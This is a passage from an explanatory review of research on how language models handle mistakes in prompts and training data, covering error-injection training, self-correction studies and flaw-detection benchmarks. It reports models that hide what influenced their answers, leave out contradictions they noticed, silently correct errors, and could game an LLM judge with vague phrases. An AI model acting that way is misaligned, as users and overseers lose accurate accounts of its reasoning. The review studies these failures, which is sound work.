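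The drop from 31% to 24% could be chance, given so few tasks. Stopping the repetition also did not help the model solve more tasks, partly because it often wrote a sentence where it should have written a call. Within each model family, the larger model was less likely to repeat itself. Codex showed the opposite trend, and nobody has run Gumaan's test on a frontier model.

### When nobody vouched for the mistake

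The main argument for copying an odd step in a demonstration is that whoever supplied it probably knows more about the job than the model does. That argument is weaker for errors that arise in ordinary use, and how much weaker depends on where the errors come from.

A model should not defer to a failed call, because the error message is evidence that the call was wrong. It should give little weight to its own earlier answers, because they add no information to what it had when it wrote them. A user's guess may reflect something the user knows, but a person who writes "I think the answer is" usually wants it checked.

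Existing code is harder to judge. It may have worked for years, and a new function that ignores the project's naming or structure makes the whole project harder to maintain, so it makes sense for an agent to follow the project in anything that could be a convention. A missing safety check is unlikely to be a convention, but it is not always a mistake either. The older function may omit the check because another part of the program has already done it. That earlier check may not cover the new function, so the agent has to find out why the older function omits the check before deciding whether the new one needs it.

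The case for flagging a mistake, however, is stronger here than with demonstrations, because people may already be relying on it. If an agent writes its own function securely but tells nobody about the existing insecure one, the insecure one stays in place. Similarly, a model may realize while pricing the third parcel that it should not have added 2 kg to the first two. If it quotes 30 euros without comment, the new price is right, but the user also needs to know that the earlier quotes were 6 and 10 euros too high.

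## Training models to handle flawed reasoning

Models copy fewer mistakes when the prompt includes a warning, but they still copy some, so researchers have also studied training. In some experiments, a model learns to write flawed reasoning, and researchers examine how much harm this does. In others, the model only reads flawed reasoning and learns to write something better, which might help it resist mistakes in a prompt.

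### Learning to write flawed solutions

Developers who train a model on machine-written solutions usually throw away those that reach a wrong answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) kept them. They had Gemma 2 27B solve problems from the MATH collection and used the solutions for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce a set of texts. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 solved 23% of the test problems after training on solutions with right answers, 19% after training on solutions with wrong answers, and 17% after training on solutions written by people. On GSM8K, it solved 40% after training on wrong-answer solutions, 38% after right-answer ones, and 29% after human ones.

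One reason is that a solution can reach a wrong answer through mostly sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer solutions and judged that six had only minor problems. They judged four of ten right-answer solutions to be fundamentally flawed. In one right-answer solution to a problem about choosing courses, Gemma counted the same three combinations three times and got 9, which happens to be correct. Style mattered too. When Gemma 2 27B reworded the human solutions without changing the mathematics, the small model's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%, probably because the new wording was closer to its own.

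To test how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate, the researchers also asked Gemma for solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and wrong answers. They mixed increasing proportions of these into the set of solutions with right answers.

| Training solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 12% |
| Human-written | 17% |
| Model-written, right answers | 23% |
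| The same, 25% fully flawed | 18% |
| 50% fully flawed | 14% |
| 75% fully flawed | 12% |
| 100% fully flawed | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that a model can tolerate a training set that is 25% flawed, and that a wholly flawed set lowers its score by 9 points. Both conclusions compare the flawed sets with human solutions, which were in a less familiar style. Compared with clean solutions by the same model, a set that is one-quarter flawed lowers the score by 5 points, nearly half of what training had added. A wholly flawed set lowers it by 15, leaving the model worse than before training. Correctness also mattered a great deal on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target number using a few given ones. Three small models scored between 16% and 21% after training on solutions with wrong answers, compared with 34% to 38% after training on solutions with right answers.

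Li and colleagues had found that deleting steps from training solutions ruins their benefit. They also tried changing the numbers in the solutions and the order of the steps. Training on 4,618 unchanged solutions raised their model's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. The average reached 63.1% when all the solutions had wrong answers, and 62.0% when 70% of all digits were replaced at random. Shuffling all the steps eliminated the gain (56.1%), and inserting extra steps throughout lowered the average to 44.5%.

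The researchers conclude that structure matters and content has little effect. But when they replaced every digit with a random one, accuracy fell to 2.7%. A likely explanation is that random errors cancel out when some digits are left intact. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random one from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched plus 7% by chance), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies will favour the right digit. It can't do so when every digit is random, because all ten digits are then equally common.

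These random digits are an unsystematic flaw, and the same calculation suggests that a systematic flaw would do more harm. If most of the training solutions added 2 kg to the weight, "add 2 kg" would become the most likely next step, and the model would learn it. "Structure" in this experiment also involves content as well as form, because the shuffled steps use results that the solution has not yet derived.

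In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on reasoning taken from different problems. They trained models with 0.5 billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a log of the cells that a standard search algorithm visited, and the resulting path. In one version, they swapped the logs so that every maze came with the log of a different maze. The models trained on swapped logs found paths about as well as those trained on correct logs, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Even models trained on correct logs could write an invalid log and then a correct path. Further reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without making the logs more valid.

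*Position* (2025), which shares authors with the maze paper, suggests that the intermediate steps help because they give the model a consistent pattern to fit, regardless of what they mean. The swapped logs kept such a pattern, since each was a proper log of some maze. The maze result is the strongest evidence that form alone can be useful, but it comes from tiny models that had never learned a language, so we can infer little from it about a model that can read and understand a clerk's working. Chandra and colleagues' wholly flawed solutions also had the form of mathematical reasoning, but they made a language model worse.

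### Rewarding correct answers after planted mistakes

A model can also read a mistake in training without learning to write it. Nam and colleagues, who measured how wrong answers in a chat worsen models' performance, tried this with three small models. They added a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, either as the user's guess or as the assistant's own earlier reply, and rewarded the model only if its final answer was right. For comparison, they trained the same models with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions without the planted answers.

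The table gives average accuracy when the test prompts also contain wrong answers, first after ordinary training and then after training with planted errors. Each average covers three datasets, one of which supplied the training questions.

| Model | Wrong answers in the test prompt | Science and general knowledge | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Three by the assistant | 39.5% → 42.8% | 46.3% → 62.7% |
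| Qwen2.5 3B | One by the user | 12.7% → 45.4% | 27.7% → 58.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Three by the assistant | 28.8% → 46.4% | 24.8% → 62.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | One by the user | 29.9% → 44.8% | 22.3% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Three by the assistant | 58.6% → 58.4% | 47.3% → 65.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | One by the user | 62.7% → 61.8% | 40.4% → 61.0% |

The paper summarizes these results as relative gains of 43% after the assistant's errors and 60% after the user's, but the gains are uneven. Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on science and general knowledge. The largest relative gain in the table, from 12.7% to 45.4%, partly reverses damage from ordinary reinforcement learning, which had made Qwen2.5 3B far easier to mislead. On ARC, a set of school science questions, that model scored 71.6% with a wrong guess in the prompt before any training, 14.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning,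 and 91.5% after training with planted errors.

The training helped less with mistakes the models made themselves. Nam and colleagues let each model try a question three times, seeing its earlier attempts but getting no feedback. On GPQA Diamond, the two Qwen models ended about 1 point above the versions with ordinary training, and Gemma 2 2B ended 8 points above. The researchers point out that a model often fails because it can't solve the problem, and learning to disregard a bad suggestion doesn't help with that.

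### Starting from a flawed first step

The planted answers in that experiment came without reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) planted a wrong reasoning step instead. They adapted RECAP, an earlier method for training models to recover from unsafe reasoning, to competition mathematics. For each problem, GPT-4o mini wrote an opening step with one subtle error, such as giving the interior angle of a polygon as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees when the formula is 180(*n* − 2)/*n*. The researchers placed this step at the start of Qwen3 4B's reply, and the model had to continue from there. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other.

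| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors planted | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors planted | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds planted | 41% | 24% |

The results in the last column are in the order one would hope for, but each test had only 100 problems. The standard error is about 4 points, so the difference between 19% and 24% could easily be chance, as Amjith and colleagues acknowledge. Even the best version solved far fewer problems after a flawed first step than without one.

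### Training on the model's own failures

Kim and colleagues began with a different problem. Reinforcement learning stops working on questions that a model almost always gets right. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at a question, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

(reward of the attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

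If all the attempts succeed, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing. The signal is strongest when about half of them fail. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, therefore made easy questions harder by starting the model off on the wrong track:

1. The model attempts each of 7,500 MATH problems 128 times. The researchers keep the 2,147 problems that it gets wrong at least once but no more than seven times.
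2. They take one failed attempt at each problem and cut it off at nine different points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. The model continues several times from each cut. The researchers choose the cut from which it succeeds about half the time.
4. Reinforcement learning then starts from that cut, with a reward for reaching the right answer.

The method raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, from 40.6% to 44.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it only to 40.7%. Cutting off every failed attempt halfway through, which skips the resource-intensive third step, worked almost as well as the full method (44.3%).

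The model also became better at recovering from its own mistakes. On 131 problems, the researchers gave each model the first 30% of one of its failed attempts. The untrained model's accuracy fell by 12.0 points, from 50.3% to 38.3%, and the trained model's by 6.5, from 53.4% to 46.9%. Better mathematical ability alone doesn't explain the smaller drop, because a model trained on fresh problems of medium difficulty scored about as well overall but lost 16.9 points.

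Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, also used a model's own failures, but without reinforcement learning. Their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models made eight attempts at each of 3,000 hard problems. The researchers kept the first half of each failed attempt, had the model continue it five times, and selected the continuations that reached the right answer. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write those continuations, giving it the flawed first half as context but not training it to write that half.

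The paper's main result is that the smaller model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 30.0% to 37.5%. Training on the model's ordinary correct solutions already raised it to 34.7%, so more than half of the gain comes from fine-tuning itself. Across seven benchmarks and both models, the paper's method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.3 to 3.3 points. Some of the "recoveries" may not involve any error to recover from, because an attempt that eventually fails can still be sound at the halfway point.

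Chen and colleagues also count phrases as evidence that their model corrects itself. On the 2024 AIME, it wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 times for a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. These counts are weak evidence, because Li and colleagues' model wrote "wait" far more often and became less accurate.

### Why planted errors may fail to teach self-correction

The most direct approach would be to show a model mistakes along with their corrections. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using four-digit multiplication, small Sudoku puzzles and three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They added one to four errors to 20% of their correct solutions, and followed each wrong step with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to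 write that sentence and the correction, but not the error.

This raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points over training on clean solutions. On Sudoku, two models gained roughly 10 points and the third gained nothing.

Wu and colleagues then cut solutions off just after an error and tested whether the model flagged it. The models usually flagged planted errors. With natural errors, made by a twin model trained only on clean solutions, Qwen2.5's detection rate in Sudoku dropped from 94% to 8%, and Gemma 3's in multiplication dropped from 83% to 20%. Qwen2.5 still detected 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%. When a model flagged a mistake and failed to fix it, it nearly always repeated the same wrong step.

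The planted errors were realistic. In multiplication, 10,000 samples from the program that planted them included an exact match for at least 95% of the natural errors. Wu and colleagues also considered whether the method failed because checking a step is as hard as working it out. That may be true of multiplication, but a Sudoku move is easy to check, and the method failed there too.

They conclude that the position of an error is what matters. A randomly placed error stands out because the model would have written something else there. A natural error occurs where a similar model assigned the highest probability to the wrong step, so rechecking tends to produce the same step. The repeated mistakes fit this explanation.

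Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own output, has been so much better at teaching self-correction. The other experiments support only part of this explanation.

| Experiment | Errors in training | Type of training | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Planted | Reinforcement | Planted | Large, uneven gains |
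| Nam and colleagues | Planted | Reinforcement | The model's own | Mostly small gains |
| Amjith and colleagues | Planted | Reinforcement | Planted | Inconclusive |
| Kim and colleagues | The model's own | Reinforcement | The model's own | About half the usual loss |
| Chen and colleagues | The model's own | Supervised | None added | Small gains |
| Wu and colleagues | Planted | Supervised | Planted | Mostly noticed |
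| Wu and colleagues | Planted | Supervised | A twin model's | Mostly missed |

Whether the errors were planted or the model's own explains these results at least as well as the type of training does. Reinforcement learning with planted errors did little for most models' own mistakes, while supervised training on a model's own failures helped somewhat. The models also differed in what they could do beforehand. Kim's and Chen's had learned from DeepSeek-R1 and could already backtrack, so training may have strengthened an existing behavior, while Wu and colleagues' models showed no self-correction before they saw planted errors. Comparing all four combinations of error source and training type on one model and one task would separate these explanations, but nobody has done so.

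The failure to transfer may matter less when the mistake is in the prompt. The clerk's extra 2 kg is someone else's step, and the models in Wu and colleagues' test were good at noticing steps they would not have written. But all five teams put the error into an attempt at the same question the model had to answer. In a demonstration, the error belongs to a different question, and the model has to decide whether to repeat it in its own answer. These experiments don't show whether the training would help the model make that decision.

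### The risk of over-correction

In all of these methods, the flawed text never changes the right answer. The model never loses anything by ignoring that text, so it could also learn to ignore conventions, such as a packaging charge.

This risk is clearest in Nam and colleagues' training, where every planted answer was wrong. A model could earn rewards by learning never to choose a suggested answer. On a question with four options, that rule raises the success rate of a random guess from 25% to 33%. The researchers did not test their trained models with correct suggestions, a test that would have exposed such a rule.

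Two other results are also less reassuring than they look. Amjith and colleagues report that planting errors in training did no harm on ordinary problems, where accuracy was 41% with or without them. But those problems came with no first step, so they did not test whether the model would reject a correct one. Wu and colleagues did not count a needless correction as an error if the corrected step was right.

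When Kim and colleagues gave the models the first 30% of a correct attempt, the untrained model improved by 20.0 points, to 70.3%, and the trained model by 12.1 points, to 65.5%. The trained model started with a higher score but finished with a lower one, so it made worse use of good reasoning. The paper calls this a mild trade-off, which is fair for a model that works alone on mathematics problems and gains more from escaping bad starts than it loses on good ones. But most worked examples from a user are presumably sound, so with those the loss could outweigh the gain.

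Training can also have the opposite effect. Symbol tuning, which trains models to pick up arbitrary labels from examples, made them more likely to follow flipped labels. A developer who used only this method would risk a model that copies the mistakes in its examples.

### A mix that rewards both

A model can't learn when to follow an odd step unless its training prompts include cases where following it is right. None of the five teams trained on worked examples of both kinds, those where following the step is right and those where it is wrong. The design proposed below uses the same two shipping quotes in every prompt and changes only the rest of the prompt.

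| Added to the two quotes | Correct price for the new parcel |
|---|---|
| A tariff with a 2 kg packaging allowance | 36 euros |
| A tariff that bills only the weight on the scale | 30 euros |
| A note that both old orders, and the new one, travel in a 2 kg crate | 36 euros |
| A note that the old orders had a 2 kg crate and the new one has a paper bag | 30 euros |
| Nothing | 36 or 30 euros, at random |

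A model that always copies the step and a model that always ignores it would each be right half the time. To do better, a model has to read the added line. The prompts would need to cover many subjects besides shipping and express the clues in many ways, or the model might learn only to look for the word "tariff". The share of conventions also has to be chosen carefully, because models learn from their training data how far to trust the information in a prompt.

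The last row is meant to teach the model to ask. Under the earlier penalties of 10 points for a wrong price and 1 for a question, asking a simulated user what the 2 kg are for is better than guessing. In the other rows, the prompt determines the price, so asking only loses a point. The developer doesn't have to label any prompt as ambiguous, because the random prices create the ambiguity.

Rewarding the model for the right price would not teach it to mention that two earlier customers paid too much. That requires a separate reward for including that note, and someone or something has to judge whether the note is adequate. A language model is the obvious choice for judging thousands of answers, but the one Jia and Mu used gave very different verdicts depending on the wording of its instructions. A model in training could learn to satisfy the judge with a vague phrase.

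With GRPO, a model that copies the 2 kg in every attempt gets the same reward each time, whether copying is right or wrong, so it learns nothing from the prompt. The developer could begin with some supervised examples of each response, or choose prompts where the model's responses still vary, much as Kim and colleagues chose their cuts.

Finding the right proportions would also take some experimenting. Chen and colleagues' model improved on four of five benchmarks when they replaced part of their recovery data with ordinary correct solutions. But when Kim and colleagues added ordinary, harder problems to their failed attempts, the average fell from 44.5% to 42.3%.

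Finally, the mistakes should resemble those that people make. Wu and colleagues found in early trials that language models were poor at inventing such mistakes, because they often flagged the error or produced an implausible one. Old invoices, laboratory records and code with known corrections would be a better source. The same archives also contain real conventions, but a developer could use a convention only where somebody had written down the reason for it.

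## Testing whether a model tells conventions from mistakes and says so

The price a model quotes for the third parcel is not enough to show whether its training worked, whichever training the developer used. A model that quotes 30 euros may have recognized the clerk's mistake, or it may have multiplied weight by rate without registering the extra 2 kg. Even if it recognized the mistake, it may not have told the user. A test therefore needs to measure separately whether the model notices the odd step, acts on it correctly, and tells the user.

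### Noticing a bad step when asked

The simplest way to measure whether a model notices mistakes is to give it a solution and ask which steps are wrong. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6,216 test cases in mathematics and 83,456 labelled steps. Song, Su and colleagues had GPT-4o add a particular kind of flaw to each correct solution, such as a contradiction or a missing condition. On their scale, guessing scores 50. The best of 25 models, o1-mini and an early reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, both scored 68.8, and people scored 83.8.

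Many of the 25 were *process reward models*, which developers train to score each step of a solution. Some of them approved almost everything:

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 (reasoning) | 89.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% |

Skywork-7B caught the most wrong steps, but only because it rejected most steps, whether right or wrong. Readers need both columns to judge these models.

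A model can also be good at picking right answers but bad at judging steps. Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, scored 47.0 on PRMBench, which is worse than guessing. When choosing among eight solutions to a problem, it picked one with the right answer 74.3% of the time, slightly more often than a model that scored 65.5 on PRMBench.

In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer, mostly small models on part of PRMBench. GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 70% to 82% of steps correctly. These percentages are on a different scale from the 68.8. They are also less impressive than they look, because only about 2.1 of every 13.4 steps in the full benchmark are wrong, so a model that accepted every step would be right about 84% of the time. The models found the first wrong step in 58% to 66% of solutions, which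 is a more useful figure.

Ling and colleagues also told the models the correct final answer, which made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. The correct answers in most corrupted demonstrations may therefore do little to help a model find the bad step.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models detected 70% to 94% of contradictions in a chain of reasoning, but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Omissions are harder to detect because a reader has to realize that something is missing, whereas a contradiction is in the text. The extra 2 kg resemble an omission because the reason for them is missing.

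### Noticing without being asked

Someone who pastes in old quotes rarely asks the model to check them. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that request matters. Its benchmark, PCBench, has 1,200 mathematics problems with a planted flaw. Each problem has two versions, one that tells the model to look for errors and one that doesn't. The table shows how often the reply pointed out the flaw.

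| Model | Not told to check | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

A quarter of the problems closely resemble a flawed demonstration. Each contains a problem, a worked solution with a mistake, and a new question on a related topic. Models pointed out these mistakes less often than plain contradictions, and the rate varied widely between models. They did worst when they had to continue a flawed solution.

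These percentages count only what the model told the user, so a model can score low even if it identified the error in its reasoning. In one problem, Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem also states that she used 182. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning identified the contradiction and returned to it repeatedly, but its answer used 182 to give a total without mentioning the conflict. Li and colleagues suspect that the same behavior explains o4-mini's 4.0%.

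The newest scores come from *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), which tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations. In one, a reader wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. Without being told to check, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 60.0% of the flaws, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.1%. When GPT-5.5 detected a flaw, it usually identified the cause (0.92 out of 1) and handled it well (0.83). Models did worst on requests that left out necessary information, which fits the results on omissions.

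The tasks are too different for a comparison with PCBench to show progress. Neither RPCBench nor PCBench measures how often a model would object to a real convention, such as a packaging charge that the firm does make. Every request in RPCBench is flawed, so a model that objected to everything would detect every flaw. PCBench includes sound versions of its problems, but its four measures use them only to compare the length of answers.

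### Noticing and acting

A model that can identify a bad step may still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how well models identify unhelpful reasoning with how well they recover from it. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. To test identification, the researchers gave each model a problem and a passage of reasoning, and asked whether the passage was useful. The passage was either empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated problem, a solution to a slightly altered version of the problem, or a wrong solution to the right problem. The larger models almost always recognized reasoning about an unrelated problem, but all the models often failed to recognize a wrong solution.

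The researchers then placed the same passages at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. Every model solved more than 70% of the problems without the passages, but adding them always lowered accuracy, with a relative drop of 92% in the worst case. Reasoning about an unrelated problem caused some of the largest drops, although the models had easily identified it. When the researchers cut the passage to a tenth of its length, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest.

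Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures after such a shortened passage. In 28, the model carried on with the wrong topic. It stopped to recheck its work in 29 of the 30, but checked only details of the problem it should not have been solving. Telling models to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Ending the passage with "But wait, let me think again" helped much more with wrong solutions, but accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

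The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. In the recognition test, the prompt named the kind of flaw to look for, which no user would do. The planted text also appeared as the model's own thinking, whereas a demonstration comes from somebody else.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, compared how models continue from sound and flawed openings. They took a model's correct solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and made the model continue from there. In the flawed version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions was right 94.8% of the time after the sound opening and 28.5% after the flawed one. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Qwen3 recovered from flawed openings more often, but it also went wrong after more than a quarter of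 the sound ones, which a test with only flawed openings would not have shown.

### Correcting without saying so

Models can also recover from an error without mentioning it, even in their reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. They checked the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately. In one case, the planted error led the reasoning to conclude 20 dollars, but the final answer was the correct 18.

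Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions silently corrected the error on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and openly corrected it on fewer than 6%. Qwen3 4B corrected it openly on 42.7% and silently on 20.1%. On the harder MATH problems, Qwen3 4B corrected it openly 81.9% of the time.

The models might have remembered the answers to these public problems, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problems again. But Phan and colleagues found the same pattern on newly written problems, and also when they hid the question and left the models only the corrupted reasoning. They also found that the models' internal states during the final answer differed clearly between runs with a planted error and runs without one. A measure based on this difference might one day detect when a model notices an error but doesn't say so.

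Silent recovery was rarer with the models' own errors. The paper reports that the 8-billion-parameter model silently recovered on 1.9% of all GSM8K questions. Its reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of the questions, so it recovered in about 11% of those cases. That is still far below the rate for planted errors, partly because models tend to make their own errors on problems they find hard.

### Admitting what influenced the answer

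A model can also copy a step without saying so. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in worked multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons for their choices. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

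The pattern in these examples fits all of them by accident, so a careful reader would mention it or disregard it. The models' explanations showed no sign of it, so a model's working that includes "10 + 2 = 12" may still omit something that affected the price.

Reasoning models disclose more, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A user who sees only the final answer may be even less likely to learn about the hint's influence.

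Sun and colleagues more recently found that coding agents rarely mention the flaws they copy. That finding is about whether agents warn of flaws, not whether they admit what influenced their code, so it doesn't show whether disclosure has improved since 2025.

OpenAI has its own evaluation of whether models follow the Model Spec, which covers honesty and the handling of instructions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each with a note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

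Guo and Wolfe do not mention flawed worked examples. They describe the prompts as simple, everyday scenarios, not trick questions. The 596 prompts cover 225 points in the Spec, an average of fewer than three per point, so even if a few contained a flawed example, those few could not show how often a model copies one. But the format would suit such a test because the conversations can include developer, user and assistant messages.

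### A direct test

The test proposed here would combine parts of these designs. Each item would have worked examples with an odd step, a new question, and usually a line showing whether the step is a convention or a mistake. The training mix described earlier works the same way, so the test would need different subjects, such as laboratory records or payroll. Copying the step should always give a different answer from ignoring it, unlike in base-8 addition, where some sums come out the same either way.

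| What varies | Settings | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of step | Convention or repeated mistake | Whether the model can tell them apart |
| Chance to check | A deciding line in the prompt, or none | Whether it uses evidence and admits when it has none |
| Number of examples | 2, 8 or 32 | Whether repetition alone persuades it |
| Source of the examples | The user's text or earlier assistant messages | Whether it is less critical of what looks like its own work |
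| Room for a comment | A free reply or a bare number | Whether it acts differently when it cannot explain itself |

Without the deciding line, the convention and the mistake produce identical prompts, so each item has three versions. Combining these with the other settings gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 conditions, or 3,600 prompts at 100 items per condition. A smaller set could add irrelevant remarks and mistakes that differ between examples. With the number of errors held constant, this set would show whether models copy only flaws that form a rule.

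The number of examples matters most when the model has nothing to check the step against. A convention and a consistent mistake would both appear in every example, so a model that flags the step less often after 32 examples than after 2 is treating repetition as evidence that the step is correct.

There is evidence that models are worse at correcting errors in their own output than in someone else's text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested models on the same errors in both settings and called the difference the self-correction blind spot. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged 64.5% across fourteen open non-reasoning models, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026). *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the ability but were not using it.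 Models may therefore scrutinize examples less when developers write them as assistant messages than when they paste them in as user text.

Each item needs three runs:

1. The model answers the prompt as it stands. This gives the price and shows whether the model told the user about the step.
2. In a separate conversation, the model lists any steps in the examples that the prompt doesn't explain. This measures noticing, and the separate conversation keeps the question from influencing the first run. Some examples here should contain no odd step, to catch models that always find one.
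3. The model answers the same question after examples without the odd step. If its answer changes, the step influenced the first run, and the researchers can check whether the model admitted it.

The test also needs a fixed definition of what counts as telling the user. A reasonable definition requires the reply to mention that the examples add 2 kg, and to state either that the reason is unknown or what the price assumes. Just writing "12 kg × 3 euros" doesn't count. A language model can apply the definition to thousands of replies, but people should check a sample of its verdicts. In RPCBench, the combined verdicts of three language models matched those of human annotators on 82.6% of 500 replies.

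### Scoring the test

Suppose a test has 100 flawed items and 100 conventional ones, each with a deciding line and room for a comment. On a flawed item, the model should leave the step out and warn the user. On a conventional item, it should apply the step without a warning, though a neutral note such as "including packaging" does no harm. The table shows scores for the warnings of four imaginary models.

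| Model | Flaws it warns about | Conventions it accepts | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Never warns | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Cautious | 50 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 72.5% |
| Balanced | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 85% |

When half the test items are flawed, a model that always warns finds every flaw but is right only half the time, the same as a model that never warns. On a benchmark with only flawed items, the model that always warns would get a perfect score.

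Some common summary scores are also too kind to it. The F1 score for detecting flaws combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that are justified:

F1 = 2 × correct warnings / (2 × correct warnings + false alarms + missed flaws)

The model that always warns gets an F1 of 200 / (200 + 100 + 0) = 0.67. The cautious model gets 100 / (100 + 5 + 50) = 0.65, although it is right on 45 more items, because F1 doesn't count correctly accepted conventions. Reporting the two columns separately avoids this problem. ProcessBench already does so for mathematics, with one accuracy for solutions that contain an error and another for solutions that don't, according to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026).

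Prices should be scored separately from warnings. Suppose the balanced model quotes the right price on 85 of the 100 flawed items and warns the user about the mistake on 70 of those. On 10 others, it gives the warning but still copies the mistake. Scoring only prices gives 85 and scoring only warnings gives 80, but only the 70 replies that get both right deserve full marks. The 15 replies that correct the price without a warning protect the new customer but leave earlier customers overcharged.

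This total should exclude items without a deciding line. A warning or a question is right on all of them, so adding 100 of them would raise the always-warning model from 50% to 67% and lower the never-warning model to 33%. A gap of less than about 11 points between two models could also be due to chance, since a score of 80% on 100 items has a standard error of 4 points.

An even split between flaws and conventions is convenient for a test, but real prompts may contain far fewer flaws. Take the earlier penalties of 10 for a wrong price and 1 for a flag that settles the matter, and suppose that the model copies any step it doesn't warn about. For 1,000 unexplained steps, the total costs are:

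| Model | Half the steps are flawed | One step in 20 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never warns | 5,000 | 500 |
| Balanced | 1,450 | 235 |

When half the steps are flawed, warning every time gives the lowest total penalty, because the balanced model misses 100 mistakes and each miss carries a heavy penalty. When one in 20 is flawed, the balanced model's total penalty is less than a quarter of that of the model that always warns, but 95 of its 135 warnings are false alarms. The best model therefore depends on how common mistakes are in the examples people supply, which a developer would have to estimate from real prompts.
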